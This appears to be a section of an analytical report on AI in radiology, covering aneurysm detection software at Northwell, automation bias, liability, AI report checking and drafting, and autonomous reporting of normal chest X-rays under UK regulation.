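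### Aneurysms that neither found

The Northwell neuroradiologists reviewed only the scans on which the radiologists and the software disagreed. As in the Stockholm comparison of hemorrhage detectors, scans with an abnormality that every reader missed were counted as healthy, so the sensitivities reported for the radiologists and the software are probably too high.

The overlap between the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of how many aneurysms both the radiologists and the software missed. The software found 110 of the radiologists' 140 aneurysms, or 78.6 percent. If its misses were independent of theirs, it would also have found 78.6 percent of the aneurysms that the radiologists missed. It found 55 of those, so the radiologists would have missed 70, and the software would have missed 15 of the same 70. The total would rise to 210, and the sensitivities would fall to 78.6 percent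 for the software and 66.7 percent for the radiologists.

Radiologists and software probably both missed more than 15 aneurysms, because tiny ones are hard for either to see. If both missed the same 45, the sensitivities would be 69 and 58 percent. The 39 percent gain would stay the same, because it compares only the software's extra findings with the radiologists' own.

The gain depends on how the neuroradiologists judged the disputed scans. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* notes that even experts have trouble labeling aneurysms smaller than 3 millimeters consistently. If another panel had rejected 10 of the 55, the gain would have been 32 percent. The table also counts the 110 agreed findings as correct without expert review, but a few errors among them would hardly change the results.

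### Small aneurysms and different patients

Many of the extra aneurysms were among the smallest in the study. The review of neurological biomarkers puts the risk of rupture at 0.36 percent for aneurysms under 4 millimeters. If all 55 were that small, the expected number of ruptures would be about 0.2. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the study's lead author, argues that small aneurysms can still matter because the risk also depends on their shape, their location and the patient. She is right that size alone can't settle the question, but the study didn't measure whether finding these aneurysms helped anyone. Some patients would have repeat scans for years, and a few might have risky operations on aneurysms that would never have ruptured.

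Some of the extra findings may also have been outside the product's intended use in the United States. According to *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, a 2025 study of Aidoc's algorithm, the FDA had cleared the software to flag aneurysms larger than 5 millimeters. The hospital in that study used it under European rules with no size limit.

The software's value varied with the type of patient. Among inpatients, 18 of its 25 extra flags were correct. It also did well in the emergency department. Among outpatients, it found only 4 extra aneurysms, fewer than its false alarms. Matthew Barish, a Northwell physician and information officer, told Russo that scans from wards and emergency departments may be more complex, which gives the software more chances to help. Aneurysms may also be rarer among outpatients, which would lower the PPV. A hospital with similar results could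 turn on the flags only for inpatients and emergency patients, but it would not know to do so from the overall gain of 39 percent alone.

Northwell has a business relationship with Aidoc. It installed the company's platform in 17 of its hospitals, according to an Aidoc press release, and is one of twelve health systems in a consortium that Aidoc (2026) announced a month before the study appeared. Hiding the output and using independent reviewers reduced the risk of bias, but a hospital with no business ties to Aidoc should repeat the test.

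### Why the gain is an upper limit

O'Sullivan's article on the study quotes Goldberg-Stein as saying the result suggests "radiologists using AI will outperform those who do not" (O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*), although no radiologist in the study used the AI. The 39 percent figure is based on the assumption that radiologists would have accepted all 55 correct flags.

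In practice, the radiologist would have to decide whether to believe a flag on a scan that looked normal. Of the 101 such flags at Northwell, only 54 percent were correct, so the radiologist couldn't rely on the flag alone. The absence of a flag could also influence the radiologist. The software flagged nothing on the 30 scans where only the radiologist found an aneurysm, and some radiologists might have dropped a finding that the software didn't support.

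The table shows how these decisions would change the results. The acceptance rates are invented.

| What radiologists do with the output | Aneurysms reported | False reports | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read without it | 140 | 11 | – |
| Accept every correct flag and no false ones | 195 | 11 | 39% |
| Accept 80% of correct flags and 20% of false ones | 184 | 20 | 31% |
| The same, but also drop 20% of the 30 aneurysms that only they found | 178 | 20 | 27% |
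| Accept every flag | 195 | 57 | 39% |

The last row has the same gain as the second but five times as many false reports. A flag could make a radiologist look again and find an aneurysm that both the radiologist and the software had missed. This would raise the gain above 39 percent, but it is probably rare.

Aneurysm software doesn't always improve a radiologist's performance. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a research model improved neither the accuracy nor the speed of two readers with 2 and 13 years of experience. The model had a sensitivity of 74 percent on MR angiograms and averaged 1.6 false marks per scan, whereas Aidoc's program raised a false alarm on about one scan in 84 at Northwell. A reader who often has to reject false marks may start to ignore the correct ones.

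A randomized trial can measure the software's whole effect, including the effect of flags that radiologists wrongly reject. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a trial in China that will compare patients' diagnoses and outcomes. The registry entry, *Blinded randomized test of an AI tool to find brain aneurysms*, lists 21 locations. The trial excludes patients with poor-quality scans, so it won't show how radiologists handle flags caused by artifacts.

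### Experiments with wrong results

To measure automation bias, researchers give radiologists software results that are sometimes wrong and check how often the radiologists follow them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with a commercial program and once without. The readings were at least four weeks apart so that the radiologists would be less likely to remember the scans. On half of the scans, the program had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. Each radiologist was compared with themselves, so differences in skill between radiologists can't explain changes between the two readings.

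Another 2025 experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested students and other readers on X-rays. The readers first answered on their own, then saw the AI's decision and a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, and could change their answer.

| | Change in accuracy, AI correct | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
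| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

Correct advice raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about as much as it did for the whole group, but wrong advice lowered it by 9.6 points, twice the drop for the whole group. Their overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, which implies that the AI was right on about 62 percent of the cases they read (0.62 × 13.0 − 0.38 × 9.6 ≈ 4.4). On these figures, the AI would have lowered the students' overall accuracy if it had been right less than 42 percent of the time.

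These experiments build on two from 2023. In the better known one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

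| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, even for the most experienced group. But the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestion, so part of the gap may be because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Choosing the exact category on a scale is also harder than saying whether a scan is normal, and a radiologist can easily be one category off without missing a cancer.

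In the other 2023 experiment, on chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues found that wrong AI results led radiologists to make more false-positive errors. Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, conclude that training radiologists to expect both kinds of error would reduce the effect. A warning alone may not be enough. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians in a chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

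The size of the effect with a product like Aidoc's is hard to predict. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong 30 percent of the time after the first 10, whereas Aidoc's program was wrong on about 2 percent of the Northwell scans (76 of 3,856, not counting aneurysms that both the program and the radiologists missed). Radiologists using a more accurate program would have fewer chances to be misled, but after seeing it get hundreds of scans right, they may check the next result less carefully than volunteers who saw frequent errors.

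### Reading before, with or after the software

Hospitals can choose when the radiologist sees the software's result. If the software reads first, the radiologist starts from its result. If the result appears beside the scan, the radiologist may look at the marked spot before the rest of the image. Hospitals can also use the software as a second reader, hiding its result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

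If the radiologist reads each scan before seeing the software's result, the radiologist's opinion stays independent, and the hospital can still count what each would have found alone. This also takes little extra time if the radiologist rereads only the scans on which the two disagree. At Northwell, those were 142 of 3,856 scans, or 3.7 percent. If the radiologist had reread only the 101 scans that the software alone had flagged, finding each extra aneurysm would have taken fewer than two rereadings on average.

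However, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's doesn't fully protect readers. All the participants in the 2025 X-ray experiment did this, and wrong advice still made them less accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and explained why they had changed their minds. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A change in confidence is easy to overlook because the report stays the same, but a more confident radiologist may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

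### Liability and the cost of disagreeing

If a radiologist rejects a correct flag, the hospital's records may show that the software marked the aneurysm, which could be used as evidence in a later lawsuit. In a 2026 mock-jury experiment with 282 participants, about 75 percent found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice. If each version had half of the participants, the difference is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Radiologists who read a scan alone and then again after a flag have read it twice, so this order might have legal as well as medical benefits. Real juries also hear from expert witnesses and may decide differently.

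Fear of a lawsuit can change which findings a radiologist reports. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the earlier formula for the best threshold, F/(F + M), gives 10 percent. Suppose rejecting a correct flag also carries a legal risk, which the radiologist considers as bad as ten false alarms. The threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. With no change in the patient, the radiologist now reports findings that are up to 95 percent likely to be false, and more patients have follow-up scans they don't need.

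At Northwell, 46 of the software's 101 extra flags were false positives. If radiologists had accepted all 101 out of caution, their PPV would have fallen from 92.7 to 77.4 percent (195/252), slightly below the software's own. A hospital could reduce the pressure to accept flags by sending disputed ones to a second radiologist, as the researchers did, so that no one has to overrule the software alone.

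### Checking a finished report

Software that checks finished reports keeps the radiologist's first reading independent. It alerts someone only if it finds an abnormality that the report doesn't mention.

Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues give examples of what such a check could catch. A radiologist reported the chest X-ray of a 62-year-old man with a history of smoking as normal. Almost four years later, a CT scan showed advanced lung cancer. When the researchers ran commercial software on the original X-ray, it marked a suspected nodule in the same part of the lung. They chose their examples for teaching, so these cases don't show how often a check would help. The software also marked nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels as disease, and someone would have had to review those alerts too.

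A larger test, published in Nature Medicine, used a program called LiON as an additional reader of liver CT scans. In *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors*, Yesil (2026) reports that among 10,333 patients in routine care, LiON helped find 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked. Fifteen were malignant, about one for every 690 patients. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a team of specialists or led to a change in treatment.

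The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether radiologists would have found some of the 51 lesions without the software. They might have, because radiologists who know that software will check their work may read less carefully. The AUC of 0.952 doesn't show how many alerts they had to review. If LiON wrongly flagged 5 percent of patients, there would have been about 500 false alarms, or 10 for each overlooked lesion. In earlier tests on archived scans, its AUC was 0.975 overall but 0.924 in patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), so false alarms may have been more common among people who already have liver disease.

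### Drafting the report

Drafting software writes a report that the radiologist corrects before signing. This could save time, unlike a software check, which only adds work, but it exposes the radiologist to the software's findings from the start.

*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. When clinicians used its drafts, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45 percent for CT and 31 percent for X-rays. These are relative reductions, so the number of discrepancies avoided depends on the original rate. If 2 percent of CT reports had a significant discrepancy without the drafts, 1.1 percent would have one with them, or 9 fewer per 1,000 scans. If the original rate was 0.2 percent, there would be about 1 fewer per 1,000.

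The account gives no information on the funding or on how the evaluation found the discrepancies. The second omission is crucial because reviewers who looked at every scan without seeing the draft could find diseases that both the draft and the radiologist had missed, while reviewers who read the draft first could have been influenced by it in the same way as the radiologist.

Some programs draft only the report's impression. Rad AI's *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* (2026) describes a comparison of impressions for 200 CT reports from cancer patients. The study's authors include a company officer. Reviewers rated harm on a scale from 1 (little or no risk) to 3, and every type of impression, including the radiologists' own, averaged about 1.0 to 1.2. A program that summarizes the radiologist's findings can misstate or omit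 one of them, but it can't point out an aneurysm the radiologist missed. The low ratings are therefore not evidence that drafting a whole report from the images is safe.

On 30 of the Northwell scans, only the radiologist found an aneurysm. If the aneurysm program had drafted the reports, it would have described the arteries on those scans as normal. If it had only checked the radiologist's reports, it would have sent no alert on those scans, but the radiologist's findings would already have been in the reports.

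Drafts might still do better overall, because radiologists may be more willing to keep a finding that is already in the text. Suppose they accept 80 percent of the software's 55 extra aneurysms when it checks their reports and 95 percent when it drafts them. Checking would bring the total to 184 aneurysms, and drafting would bring it to 192, minus any of the 30 that radiologists overlook when working from a draft. If they overlook more than about 8 of the 30, checking would find more aneurysms. Drafting would probably also leave more of the 46 false alarms in the final reports, since radiologists would have to notice and delete each one.

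## Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

When software checks or drafts a radiologist's report, a radiologist still looks at the scan. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, examines a proposal to remove that step for many patients in the United Kingdom. Software would analyze every chest X-ray and issue the final report when it was highly confident that the X-ray was normal. All other X-rays would go to a radiologist as before, and the doctor who requested the X-ray could still ask a radiologist to review a normal result.

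ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first fully autonomous imaging product with a CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, according to MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022). It reports an X-ray as healthy or, if it can't rule out disease, passes it on. A clinic in Kaunas that takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year uses it for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

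### A very low threshold

Software that reports alone has to miss very little, so it must refer an X-ray to a radiologist at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality. It therefore refers many normal X-rays too. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) measured this trade-off at four Danish hospitals. Louis Plesner's team adapted a commercial product that gives each X-ray 85 scores for abnormal findings, and used the highest as the overall score. Two chest radiologists who had not seen the scores judged 1,231 of 1,961 X-rays abnormal. The other 730 were normal or showed only minor findings from a preset list. The numbers of misses below are calculated from the sensitivities.

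| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared (of 730) | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake (of 1,231) | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9 to 99 percent clears about 15 more normal X-rays for each additional abnormal one missed, while lowering it from 99 to 98 percent clears only three or four. Specificity is low partly because a false alarm on any of the 85 findings keeps a normal X-ray from being cleared.

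In their reports, the hospitals' radiologists had missed 158 of the abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2 percent. When the team set the software to the same sensitivity, it also missed 158, but 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. The radiologist who graded the misses didn't know whether the software or a radiologist had made them. Plesner suggests in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, that radiologists, unlike the software, take the patient's situation into account. For example, a 67-year-old woman had a tumor that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and the patient was referred for a CT scan, but the software would have cleared the X-ray at the 98 percent setting.

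Software with the same sensitivity as radiologists can therefore be less safe. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4 percent to make as few critical misses as the radiologists.

### What the cleared X-rays contained

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients at four hospitals around Copenhagen. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different product, from Annalise, in shadow mode at five NHS sites for a year. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including two very large ones from Moscow and India.

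| | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Misses among those cleared | Miss rate among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 (1 critical) | 7.7% |
| NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 (clinically significant only) | 0.25% |
| Moscow | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290 | 0.09% |
| India | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011 | 0.10% |

The studies counted misses differently. The Danish team counted even minor findings as abnormal, and 72 percent of its patients had at least one. Storey and colleagues counted only clinically significant misses and put the rate at 0.05 percent of all X-rays. Only patients whose X-rays the software cleared were at risk of such a miss, and their rate was five times as high, about 1 in 400. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped other structures.

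The Moscow result should be the most informative because it comes from routine use on a continuous stream of preventive examinations, but its published sensitivity of 99.9 percent is probably inflated. The review lists no false alarms and counts 45 percent of the X-rays as abnormal, although it gives a usual range of 1 to 20 percent. The study probably counted as abnormal every X-ray the software did not clear. If 5 percent of the X-rays were really abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99 percent, and if only 1 percent were, it would be 95 percent.

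The Indian result shows why a low miss rate among cleared X-rays is not enough to judge the software by. Only 0.1 percent of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, about the same as in Moscow, but by the review's reconstruction the software missed a third of all abnormal X-rays (1,011 of 3,033). The 0.1 percent figure was so low because only 3 in 1,000 patients had an abnormality.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical practice, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Vasilev also led the Moscow study. In their analysis, the software did much better in the general population than in hospital patients, so results from check-ups are a poor guide to how it would perform in an emergency department.

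### Comparing the software with radiologists' misses

In the 2023 Danish study, radiologists' reports missed 299 of 1,078 abnormal chest X-rays (28 percent) and 39 of 597 critical ones (6.5 percent). ChestLink cleared only 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and 1 of 617 critical ones as normal. Plesner said in a news release that the team could not find a case in which the software made a major mistake, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*.

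This comparison is the strongest argument for autonomous reporting, but it doesn't show that patients would have fewer missed findings. ChestLink passed 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays to radiologists, and in the proposed workflow the same radiologists would read them and could miss the same findings. Knowing that an X-ray came from this group would hardly help them, because 78 percent of the group was abnormal, compared with 72 percent of all the X-rays. The software's high sensitivity mainly limits how many new misses it adds.

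The most important measure is how many of the wrongly cleared X-rays a radiologist would have caught. In the NHS trial, experts found the 31 significant misses by reviewing X-rays on which the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed. Autonomous reporting would therefore have spared radiologists about 400 readings for each significant finding it missed.

The time saved could make up for these losses. Based on the trial's figures, about 28,900 abnormal X-rays would still have gone to radiologists. If fewer interruptions and less fatigue helped radiologists detect just over 0.1 percent more of these, they would find about 31 more abnormalities, though many would be less serious than the ones lost. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies in their wider review of AI in radiology assessed patient outcomes.

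### One verdict on the whole image

Software that reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist has to rule out every possible finding, including those it wasn't trained to detect. A hemorrhage detector has a narrower task, because a radiologist still reads the rest of the scan after a negative result. In the Trillium test, all four models classified an obvious pneumomediastinum as normal, and the patient could have been sent home if no radiologist had read the X-ray.

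The other failures become more dangerous for the same reason. On the noisiest images of the plastic chest, the nodule program made almost no marks, and an autonomous system without a quality check could treat that as a normal result. A pneumothorax detector that relies on seeing chest drains would be most likely to clear the patients who have not yet received a drain.

A shift in the scores could also look like an improvement, because radiologists would have fewer X-rays to read even if the software missed more abnormalities. A bell-curve model roughly fits the 2024 Danish results if normal X-rays have a mean score of 0, abnormal ones have a mean of 2.25 and the software clears those scoring below −0.07. It then clears 47 percent of normal X-rays and 1 percent of abnormal ones. If a new X-ray machine lowered every score by 0.5, the software would clear 67 percent of normal X-rays and 3.4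 percent of abnormal ones, more than tripling the number of missed abnormalities.

Even a correct reading of the image may not answer the doctor's question. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan despite a normal chest X-ray, and a radiologist who saw the referral could recommend one. Oxipit acknowledges in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* that its software considers only the X-ray.

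The word "normal" also needs a definition. An old scar may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease but worrying in a 25-year-old. If the definition excludes every minor or age-related change, the software can report few older patients' X-rays as normal, but if it allows them, the software must distinguish harmless changes from those that matter. The 2026 paper recommends that professional bodies or regulators first agree on a definition and that manufacturers disclose the one they used.

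### Who may report an X-ray in the UK

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, govern medical X-rays in Great Britain. They require a referrer to request each examination, a practitioner to decide whether it is justified, and an operator to carry out the practical steps. One of these steps is clinical evaluation, the recorded interpretation of the image and its implications.

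The operator who evaluates an X-ray can be a radiologist or a radiographer with appropriate training, according to the Society of Radiographers' briefing *Ionising radiation (medical exposure) regulations*. But the operator has to be a person. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (2024) treats interpretation software as equipment that may support clinical evaluation "but cannot be used autonomously". The 2026 paper concludes that UK law currently prohibits autonomous reporting. The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle a dispute over what the regulations mean.

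ChestLink's CE mark does not remove this obstacle. Data-protection law adds another, because Article 22 of the UK GDPR lets people opt out of purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Hospitals would need a way to send the X-rays of patients who opt out to a radiologist. Many patients might do so, since 80 percent of respondents in a survey cited by the paper supported AI in radiology but only 5 percent supported autonomous AI.

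The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as neither currently allowed nor well supported by evidence. The college wants regulators to require stronger evidence for software that acts more independently or has a greater effect on patients.

The rules may change. In September 2026, a national commission advising the government published 44 recommendations on AI in healthcare. It proposed that oversight of systems that can make autonomous decisions should "mirror" how healthcare professionals are assessed, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. It also proposed authorizing products in stages, so that hospitals could use them in controlled settings while collecting more evidence. *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that all 44 recommendations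 have since been accepted, although this does not in itself amend IR(ME)R.

Liability is also unsettled. Manufacturers usually state in their instructions that the healthcare professional is responsible for any decision, which makes little sense if no professional has seen the X-ray. The Royal College lists alternatives including shared liability between the manufacturer and the hospital, and sole liability for the manufacturer when its product works autonomously. The commission recommends that contracts assign responsibilities clearly, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. A contract can settle whether the manufacturer or the hospital pays, but it can't settle what standard a court should apply to a report that no person wrote.

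### Shortages and reporting delays

The 2026 paper puts the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30 percent, rising to 40 percent by 2028, and estimates that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Its sources for the backlog include a 2015 workforce census, so the backlog estimate may be out of date.

Chest X-rays make up about 40 percent of diagnostic imaging. If software cleared 20 percent of them, as in the NHS trial, radiologists would have 8 percent fewer examinations to read. They would probably save less than 8 percent of their reading time, because a normal chest X-ray is much quicker to read than a CT or MRI scan.

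Even so, a small reduction can clear a backlog. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and its staff can report 900. The backlog grows by 100 a week. If software reported 200 of them, the staff would have 800 left and could cut the backlog by 100 a week. Patients with normal X-rays would also get results sooner. In a study from Singapore that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, the software finished an average of 819 minutes (nearly 14 hours) before the radiologist approved the report.

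Experience with supervised AI suggests that autonomous reporting may save less time than predicted. In the Royal College's 2024 census, 56 percent of radiology departments reported that AI had not changed their workload and 37 percent that it had increased it. Autonomous reporting should do better because it removes readings instead of adding a result to check, but the audits and opt-outs would take up some of the time saved.

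The paper also warns that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays may become worse at recognizing them, and that trainees need to learn what normal looks like. In the NHS trial, the software would have only modestly reduced the share of normal X-rays among those radiologists read, from about 53 percent to 43 percent. The drop would be larger at a check-up clinic where software cleared most of the X-rays.

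### How many cleared X-rays to re-read

When the software reports an X-ray on its own, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its result, so the paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared X-rays. Oxipit advertises a dashboard on which a hospital can trace every automated report, but someone still has to check whether the reports are correct.

Finding no misses in a small sample is weak evidence that the miss rate is low. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding none in n X-rays is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 X-rays, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so an audit of 300 with no misses shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 percent. At the NHS trial's rate of 0.25 percent, such an audit would find no misses 47 percent of the time.

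Larger audits can detect a change, but not reliably. Suppose a hospital re-reads 1,000 cleared X-rays and raises an alarm if it finds at least three misses. With an expected number of misses λ = 1,000 × p, the chance of an alarm is approximately

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

If the miss rate is an acceptable 0.1 percent, λ is 1 and the chance of a false alarm is 8 percent. If the miss rate triples to 0.3 percent, λ is 3 and the audit detects the change 58 percent of the time. Re-reading 3,000 X-rays and setting the alarm at six misses raises the chance of detection to 88 percent, with about the same chance of a false alarm.

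The second reader will also overlook some findings. If that reader catches 72 percent of the missed abnormalities, the same as the share of all abnormalities identified in the Danish reports, the 1,000-scan audit has only a 37 percent chance of detecting the tripled rate. Having two radiologists re-read each X-ray would help but would double the re-reading work.

The software would have cleared 12,422 X-rays in a year across all five NHS sites. Re-reading 1,000 a month would use up nearly all the saving, and re-reading 3,000 a year would use up about a quarter. Hospitals could share the work through the single national monitoring system that the Royal College recommends, although pooled results can hide a failure at one hospital. Random samples are also nearly useless for finding missed cases of rare diseases. If the software misses a particular disease on 1 in 10,000 cleared X-rays, an audit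 of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including a missed case.

Hospitals could find missed cancers much more efficiently by using cancer registries, which record new diagnoses. Suppose software clears 100,000 X-rays and 200 of the patients are diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Radiologists could re-read those 200 X-rays, mixed with X-rays of healthy people so they wouldn't know which patients had cancer. If the tumor was visible on 50 of the 200, the hospital would find one miss for every four cancer patients' X-rays, compared with one for every 2,000 X-rays in a random sample. But the results would arrive more than a year after the X-rays and cover only cancer, so hospitals would still need random audits for conditions such as pneumothorax.

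Vasilev and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which two independent AI products analyze each X-ray and only those that both classify as normal skip the radiologist. They estimate that the Moscow program would still cost 40.4 percent less than standard reading, compared with 43.7 percent less with one product. They expect the second product to eliminate all clinically significant errors, which is unlikely because different systems can miss the same abnormalities. At Stanford, for example, five networks all missed 117 of the hemorrhages that a commercial product had missed.

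### Exclusions and switching the software off

A hospital can reduce the risk by limiting which X-rays the software may clear. It could exclude children, patients who have had chest surgery, portable X-rays and poor-quality images. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* includes an appendix on misdiagnosis in children when hospitals use software outside its intended use. The hospital should also check the referral, so that a radiologist always reads the X-ray of a smoker who is coughing up blood. Each exclusion reduces the time saved, and rules based on the referral work only if the referring doctor has mentioned the symptom.

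The hospital also needs to decide in advance when to stop. An unexpected change in the share of X-rays cleared would be the quickest warning. In the bell-curve example, the drop in scores raises the share of all X-rays cleared from 18 to 27 percent. With 1,000 X-rays, the usual control limits around 18 percent are 14.4 and 21.6 percent, so 27 percent would fall well outside them. An average site in the NHS trial takes about 240 chest X-rays a week, so it would need about a month to collect 1,000.

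Hospitals should pause autonomous reporting after some events, even if there is no sign of harm yet. After an update to the AI or an X-ray machine, radiologists could read every X-ray until the AI passes a test on images from the new setup. They should also read every X-ray while the hospital investigates an audit alarm. A single missed emergency is not enough to estimate a miss rate, but it should prompt a search for other X-rays from the same machine or with the same finding.

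Switching the software off works only if radiologists can take over its work. Radiologists at the five NHS sites would together have had to read about 240 more chest X-rays a week, a quarter more than they would with the software on. A department that had cut staff to match the lower workload would start building a backlog as soon as it stopped using the software.
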